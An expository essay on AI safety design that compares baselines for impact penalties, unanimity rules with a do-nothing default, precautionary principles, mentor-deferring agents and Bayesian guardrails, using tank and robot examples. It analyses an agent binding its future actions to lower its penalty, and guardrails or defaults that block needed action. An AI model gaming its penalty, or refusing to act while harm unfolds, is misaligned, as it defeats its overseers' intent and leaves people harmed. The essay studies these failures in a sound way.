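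Suppose a surgical robot makes an incision that it plans to close an hour later. If the rollout assumes the robot follows its own policy, the wound gets closed and the incision looks minor. If the rollout assumes the robot does nothing after the incision, the patient bleeds to death, and the penalty may be large enough to prevent the operation. The first prediction is better if the robot works as planned, and the second is better if it loses power. A sensible comparison would include whoever takes over when the robot stops, because with a surgeon standing by, a shutdown would delay the operation rather than kill the patient.

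If the robot does start operating, it faces the same problem as the car at the red light. It is penalized for the patient's death when it makes the cut, and closing the wound doesn't reduce that penalty. So a penalty that discourages plans with no safe stopping point doesn't ensure that the agent finishes such a plan once it has started. Letting the rollout follow the agent's own policy wouldn't fix the red light problem either, because driving on is still the no-op there and the car hits the pedestrian in both worlds.

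### An agent that restricts itself to save on penalties

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it would now choose to prevent its later self from acting freely. This is usually a bad sign, because other people can exploit such an agent by selling it ways to bind itself. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) discusses an example in which a penalty based on attainable utility makes an agent dynamically inconsistent.

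A robot moves around a grid with two buttons. It gets a reward of r the first time it stands on the blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of p for standing on the red button. From n steps away, the red button is worth pγⁿ, so moving from a distance of n to a distance of m incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps, passes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps away from it. A detour takes 46 steps and leads the robot up to 30 steps away from the red button.

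The robot can also block itself from moving south for more than 30 steps, which reduces its reward only through the penalty. The red button lies to the south, so the robot can't reach it until the block ends, wherever it goes in the meantime. The robot receives one penalty for this loss and can then take the direct route without further penalties. The table shows the results for r = 2, p = 1, γ = 0.9 and a block of 31 steps.

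| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the direct route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Take the detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot has no reason to go south in any of these plans. The block changes only what it *could* have done, which is what the penalty measures. Losing access to the red button once adds less to the total penalty than getting closer to it and then moving away, since both of those moves are penalized. This result depends on the numbers. With γ = 0.99, the penalties are 0.08 for the direct route and 0.22 for the block, so the robot leaves itself free.

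Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency comes from measuring impact by the best the agent could do with its available actions, not from restarting the comparison at every step. The agent can change the measurement by changing which actions are available to it. The other two baselines have the same weakness when combined with attainable utility. A penalty that depended only on states would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting its later choices.

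One reply is that the inconsistency comes from leaving the block out of the description of the world. If the state records whether the robot can move south, the penalty becomes an ordinary reward function of the state, and the robot is formally consistent. Armstrong accepts this but points out that the robot does the same thing under either description, which is to put its later self in a state where going south has no effect. Another reply is that self-restriction can be welcome, for instance when an agent gives up general abilities and keeps only those its task requires. That is a fair answer for the robot with the buttons, but it is less reassuring if an agent can lower its penalty while remaining just as able to do damage that the auxiliary reward functions don't cover.

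### Better defaults than the no-op

Because the no-op crashes the car in the driving example, designers could compare the agent's actions with a safer default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. The car then arrives intact in the baseline, so spilt coffee counts as a difference. But following the road doesn't apply to an agent that cooks or runs a chemical plant, and they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task.

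Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy that they know to be safe. Insulin pumps already have a similar default, a preset basal rate. Designing such a policy takes a lot of work for each task, and experts can't always do it. Lindner and colleagues call finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an open problem that researchers have to solve before they can use impact penalties there.

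In the comments on Krakovna's post, published under the name Vika, Alex Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each state. This policy would represent what normally happens, and the penalized agent would improve on it. Designers would not have to write the default by hand, but they would still have to choose what the simple policy learns from. The agent could also repeat the simple policy's mistakes without penalty. If the simple policy sometimes runs red lights, the agent would not be penalized for running one of those lights, but stopping would count as a departure. The simple policy would also need retraining wherever normal behaviour is different.

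Using what people expected the agent to do as the default would suit ordinary traffic, but it requires a lot of information from people, who may disagree or have no clear expectation, and no one has a straightforward way to code it. All these substitutes for the no-op depend on knowledge of what should happen in a particular setting. The no-op is convenient because it requires no such knowledge, but for the same reason it prescribes the same inaction whether a car is parked or moving.

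Researchers still use the stepwise comparison despite these faults. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action and doesn't penalize inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility with a baseline action and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs. This limits how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run, but somebody still has to choose the baseline action.

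The table compares the three baselines. The entries on offsetting and delayed harm apply when the designer has not changed the task reward to correct the agent's behaviour.

| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interference:** does the agent stop processes it did not start? | Yes, with most deviation measures; it takes the sushi | No | No |
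| **Undesirable offsetting:** does it undo the purpose of its task? | Not in the vase game, since the vase was whole at the start | Yes, with most deviation measures; it puts the vase back | No |
| **Delayed harm:** does it have a reason to prevent harm it has set in motion? | Yes; it closes the door | Yes; it closes the door and stops at the light | No; with rollouts it pays in advance, and without them it may never pay |
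| **Harmful default:** does harm count if it would happen without the agent's intervention? | Yes, but so do harmless changes | No, if the harm was already on its way when the agent started | No; the no-op costs nothing, even in a moving car |

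## What a do-nothing default costs an agent that waits for its models to agree

A cautious designer may want an agent to act only when acting is better according to all its models of the world. When the models disagree, the agent takes its fallback action. If the fallback is to do nothing, the world keeps changing while the agent waits.

### The unanimity rule and Bewley's inertia

Let M be the set of models the agent finds plausible, V_m(a) the expected value of action a if model m is correct, and d the fallback action. Under the unanimity rule, the agent

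takes a instead of d only if V_m(a) > V_m(d) for every model m in M

If no action meets this condition, the agent takes d. The agent ignores how probable each model in M is and how large a gain or loss it predicts. Adding models to M can only make departures from d rarer. If each model has a 90 per cent chance of favouring a particular good action, independently of the others, three models all favour it 73 per cent of the time, ten models 35 per cent and twenty models 12 per cent.

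The rule has a source in economics, Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986. Bewley starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. In Bewley's theory, an uncertain person has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another only if the first has a higher expected value under all of them. Many pairs of options then can't be ranked. To say what people do in those cases, Bewley adds an *inertia assumption* that a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

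Waiting for one's models to agree would explain why investors pass up opportunities that are hard to evaluate, and why people who disagree about the odds rarely bet with each other. If one person puts the chance of rain at 30 to 60 per cent and another at 50 to 80 per cent, no bet is attractive to both.

Bewley describes inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but "not a consequence of" it. Choosing an option that can't be ranked against the status quo would be equally rational. Inertia does protect people from a *money pump*, a cycle of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. The theory therefore shows that staying put can be rational, but it gives no reason to think that staying put is the better choice.

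### What the status quo is when the world moves

"Keep the status quo" has one meaning in a static world, but in a changing one it could mean keeping the current state, carrying on with the current plan or taking the no-op. Suppose the bath is at 150 litres with the tap open, and the agent planned to close the tap at 190. Keeping the state means closing the tap now, carrying on with the plan means closing it in four minutes, and repeating the no-op means leaving it open until the room floods.

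For Bewley, rejecting a new alternative means carrying on with what one had already planned, which can include plenty of action. An agent that drops its plan and goes idle as soon as its models disagree is therefore not following his assumption.

He also considers people who foresee that new options will turn up. He proves that such a person can have a plan that no other plan beats under every distribution, and that takes up new options only when doing so is an improvement. But the proof requires the payoffs from new options to be independent of the payoffs from old ones, and without a condition like this, such a plan may not exist. Drift usually violates this independence. For example, whether the tap is running determines both what happens if the agent leaves the bathroom alone and what it gains by closing the tap.

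One of Bewley's examples shows how inertia can go wrong. Someone will earn either 3 or 5 later, thinks the chance of earning only 3 is between 1/6 and 1/3, and can borrow now. If they don't consider insurance, borrowing 2 is defensible. When an insurer later makes an offer, no amount of insurance is an improvement under every probability in the range, so they refuse it. But if they had allowed for even a small chance of the offer, borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance would have been better under every probability. They missed this plan even though each of their choices followed the unanimity rule. An agent that waits for its models to agree should at least compare whole plans, including what it would do later.

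### A tank that may be filling

The gauge on a storage tank shows the liquid rising, but the meter on the inlet pipe shows no flow. An agent can open a relief valve, which wastes some of the contents at a cost of 10. The agent has three plausible models: liquid is coming in fast, it is coming in slowly, or the gauge is faulty and the tank isn't filling. An option's *regret* under a model is how much more it costs than the cheapest option under that model.

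| Option | Cost if inflow is fast | Cost if inflow is slow | Cost if the gauge is faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 60 | 0 | 90 |

Opening the valve is much better under two models and slightly worse under the third. The unanimity rule rejects any action that is worse under even one model, so the agent keeps the valve closed. It would do so even if fast inflow did a million units of damage.

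If the three models are equally likely, doing nothing has an average loss of 53 and opening the valve has an average loss of 10. Doing nothing has the lower average loss only if the probability of a faulty gauge is above 83 per cent, even if all the remaining probability goes to slow inflow, or above 90 per cent if it all goes to fast inflow.

Now suppose the tank overflows after 5 hours if inflow is fast and after 8 if it is slow. An inspector needs 6 hours to find out which model is right. Opening the valve takes effect immediately and costs 10, no matter when the agent does it.

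| Plan | Fast inflow | Slow inflow | Faulty gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never open it | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Wait for the 6-hour inspection, then decide | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait for an inspection that takes only 4 hours, then decide | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the inspection takes 4 hours, waiting is right because it is never worse than opening the valve now, and it saves 10 if the gauge is faulty. If the inspection takes 6 hours, the tank may overflow an hour before the agent learns that inflow is fast.

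The agent could also wait until just before the fifth hour and open the valve if it still has no inspection result. Under every model, this plan is at least as good as opening the valve now, and it is better by 10 if the inspector finishes early and finds a fault. But the unanimity rule blocks this plan too, because opening the valve then is worse than doing nothing if the gauge is faulty.

### The option that never has to win

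The agent departs from its fallback action only if another action does better under every model. It therefore keeps the fallback whenever each alternative fails to beat it under at least one model, even if the fallback does very badly under the others.

Suppose the engineers had built the valve to stand open, and the agent had to decide whether to close it. Closing it would be worse if inflow is fast or slow, so the agent would leave it open. The models and costs are the same as before, but the valve stays open instead of closed because the engineers chose a different default, and the agent's largest regret falls from 90 to 10.

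Any rule that leaves options unranked needs a way to break the deadlock, and a fixed default is at least predictable, but the choice of default still needs its own justification. In a static world, doing nothing is justified because the agent can still act later and loses little by waiting. In the tank, if inflow is fast, the agent loses its chance to act after five hours.

### Making inaction pass the same test

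A designer could instead hold doing nothing to the same test as acting, allowing either option only if it beats the other under every model. In the example, opening the valve fails this test if the gauge is faulty, and doing nothing fails if liquid is coming in. With neither option permitted, the agent still leaves the valve closed, as it would under the no-op default. But the deadlock can now be detected, so the designer can have the agent raise an alarm when it happens.

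Environmental law has a version of this problem in the *precautionary principle*, under which regulators guard against possible harms before science has established them. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. In the cases that matter, both regulating and not regulating create some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids both and everything in between.

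Two of the official wordings he quotes support opposite decisions about the tank. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. If opening the valve is the activity, the valve stays closed. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so doubts about the gauge are no reason to leave the valve closed.

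Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they overlook some of the risks. They measure losses against the status quo, neglect the benefits they miss by keeping it, and tend to believe that nature is benign, so they see danger as coming mainly from human intervention. A do-nothing default builds similar habits into an agent. It attributes the 10 units of wasted liquid to the agent's action but doesn't attribute the 100 units of damage to its inaction.

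Sachs (2011) defends the principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* and calls the charge of paralysis a mischaracterization. He defines the strong principle as a presumption in favour of regulating an activity that poses a serious threat, and the activity's proponents can overcome the presumption with evidence. The United States already reviews new drugs this way. The principle can even include a cost-benefit test that requires the proponents to show that the benefits exceed the costs. Sachs concedes that the principle shouldn't be the framework for every risk.

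Sachs's reply works well when the activity is something new, such as selling a new chemical, and people can live with the present situation in the meantime. With the tank, somebody first has to decide which activity is the risky one. If it is opening the valve, the presumption keeps the valve closed, but if it is running a tank that may be overfilling, the burden falls on whoever wants the valve closed, and the agent opens it. The reply therefore supports having a default, but not making inaction the default everywhere.

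An agent can also stop requiring its models to agree and compare worst cases instead. Bewley discusses a rival theory by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which people choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule ranks every pair of options, so it needs no default. For the tank, the worst case is a cost of 10 with the valve open and 100 with it closed, so the agent opens it. A fixed limit can give the same answer. If the designer forbids any option that could cost more than 20 under a plausible model, the agent may open the valve but may not do nothing. With a limit of 5, both options are forbidden, which is the problem Sunstein describes.

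### The best case for doing nothing

Acting often has a larger downside than it does in the tank example. Suppose that in a fourth plausible model the relief pipe is corroded, so that opening the valve bursts it and causes a loss of 500, while leaving it closed causes no loss. The largest regret is now 500 for opening the valve and still 90 for doing nothing. Doing nothing, which the unanimity rule selects, now also minimizes the largest regret. But the rule also selected doing nothing when opening the valve could waste at most 10.

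Unanimity also makes an agent harder to trick into acting. If the agent instead acts on worst cases, an attacker who wants the valve open needs to plant only one plausible model in which doing nothing is disastrous. Under unanimity, the attacker has to corrupt every model in which opening it is worse than leaving it closed. Unanimity doesn't protect the agent from being tricked into doing nothing, though. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow needs just one model in which leaving the valve closed is better.

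A default may also carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, describe an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If the people who wrote the form made the most common choice the default, accepting it may be wise, although copying others can also lead a whole group into a poor decision. Engineers who built a valve to stay closed presumably had reasons, but those reasons are much weaker evidence about a tank that may be overfilling than about normal operation.

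An agent that does nothing adds no danger of its own if it didn't start the process and nobody has stopped watching the tank because the agent is there. Even then, this shows only that the agent isn't the cause of the harm. The case for doing nothing is strongest when a wrong action would be worse or harder to undo than a delay, and there is enough time to find out more.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that has no built-in preference for the no-op. It ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its beliefs, for example 95 per cent. It then chooses

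the policy π with the highest value of min V_m(π), taking the minimum over the models it kept

This agent treats doing nothing as one policy among many and gives its worst case the same weight as any other policy's. With the three original models and their losses, it opens the valve.

Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent can defer to a *mentor*, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own future reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if that estimate is zero, meaning that every policy might earn no further reward.

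Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the initial probability of a particular pessimistic model. It matches the real world until E happens, after which the reward is zero for ever. As long as the agent keeps this model, any action that causes E looks worthless. If w_E is 0.001, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires β = 0.99999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing.

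Drift complicates this guarantee. Opening a relief valve also counts as an event, so if the valve has never opened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to open it. If the tank is about to overflow whatever anyone does, the agent's estimate drops to zero and it defers to the mentor. The theorem still holds because the tank then overflows while the mentor is in control. A random draw may have handed control to the mentor sooner, but the estimate alone can trigger the handover too late.

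The mentor in this theory also answers within a single step. A mentor who takes six hours would be no better for the tank than the inspector. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, and their performance results apply only in the long run.

### When a guardrail rejects everything

A *guardrail* is a separate check that can block an agent's proposed actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose one that rejects an action if

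the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory > C

where C is the acceptable risk. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With three theories at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, those shares are 1, 0.33 and 0.1, so α = 0.2 keeps the first two and α = 0.05 keeps all three. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk.

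Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game where an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and the game explodes if a reward is too high. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. If it rejected all ten options, the episode ended. Nothing bad can happen after that, so the only harm the test can measure from total rejection is lost reward. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a remedy, but they worry about how much it would hamper the agent, not about what might go wrong while the agent is idle.

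In the tank example, the result depends on whether "leave the valve closed" is on the list of actions the guardrail checks. If it is, and harm means an overflow, the guardrail rejects it because the tank is certain to overflow if inflow is fast. If the valve stays closed only because the list is empty, the guardrail doesn't check that outcome.

Later proposals go part of the way towards an answer. In *Superintelligent Agents*, to shorten its title, the guardrail does more than block: *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it could point towards the safest option when some readings of a policy imply harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it:

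excess risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The system withholds the answer if the excess is above a threshold. Suppose the tank has a 60 per cent chance of overflowing if the system stays silent and a 20 per cent chance if it issues a warning. The excess is −1.8, so the system may issue the warning. But silence always has an excess of zero, even when it leaves a 60 per cent chance of harm, so the check can never reject it. The 2026 paper treats withholding as conservative because it assumes that nothing downstream acts without an answer. It adds that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent would need a conservative default action or policy.

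*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, similarly assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent reconsiders. When its guardrail blocks an action, the agent gets feedback and proposes another action from the same state. That is reasonable for a settings menu, but a tank that is filling will be fuller by the time the agent makes a new proposal.

### How long the models can be left to disagree

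An agent that waits needs to be able to act once it knows which model is right. Let I_m be the inaction function according to model m, and let K be the number of steps until the agent can settle the disagreement and respond. The no-op is acceptable in state s if

for every plausible model m, the state after K idle steps, I_m applied K times to s, is still recoverable

If this condition holds, the agent can still prevent the harm whichever model turns out to be right. The agent finds out too late if the condition fails for the model that turns out to be right. Checking the last step is enough, at least in a world without chance, because an agent that can still prevent the harm after K idle steps could also have prevented it from any earlier step by idling until then. The condition covers only harm that the agent can avoid by acting in time, so smaller losses during the wait need to be counted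 separately.

The tank fails this test because the inspection takes 6 hours and, if inflow is fast, the tank overflows after 5. A 4-hour inspection passes, but only if the response is quick. If someone needs an hour to reach the valve and the valve takes another half hour to take effect, K is 5.5 hours and the tank fails again.

When the test fails, the agent can look for an option between the full remedy and doing nothing. Suppose it can open the valve slightly at a cost of 3, which halves the rate at which the tank fills. Even with fast inflow, the tank now lasts 10 hours, so the inspector has time to finish. The total cost is 13 if liquid is coming in and 3 if the gauge is faulty, which is at most 3 more than the best plan under either model. The unanimity rule would reject this option too, because doing nothing costs 0 if the gauge is faulty.

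When the models disagree about the drift itself, as they do here, the shortest deadline limits how long the agent can wait. The tank overflows after 5 hours if inflow is fast, so the agent can't rely on the 6.5-hour average of the 5- and 8-hour deadlines, even though it would seem to leave time for the inspection. Likewise, the unstable plant described earlier can be left alone for 16 steps if deviations grow by 10 per cent a step, but for only 5 if they grow by 20 per cent. An agent that finds both rates plausible should wait no more than 5 steps.

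Sometimes waiting is enough to settle the disagreement. If the liquid is 50 centimetres below the rim, it rises 10 centimetres an hour with fast inflow, about 6 with slow inflow and not at all with none. A reliable gauge that measures changes to within a centimetre could distinguish these rates in an hour, and waiting that long would be safe. In the example, however, the models disagree about whether the gauge works, so watching it for longer doesn't help.

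The condition also depends on which models count as plausible. If all of them underestimate the drift, the agent will meet the condition and still wait too long. If the designer includes every imaginable model, the tank will overflow within a minute in one of them, so no wait is acceptable, and the relief pipe will be corroded in another, so opening the valve isn't safe either. The agent then has to weigh how likely and how bad each outcome is, which the unanimity rule was supposed to make unnecessary.
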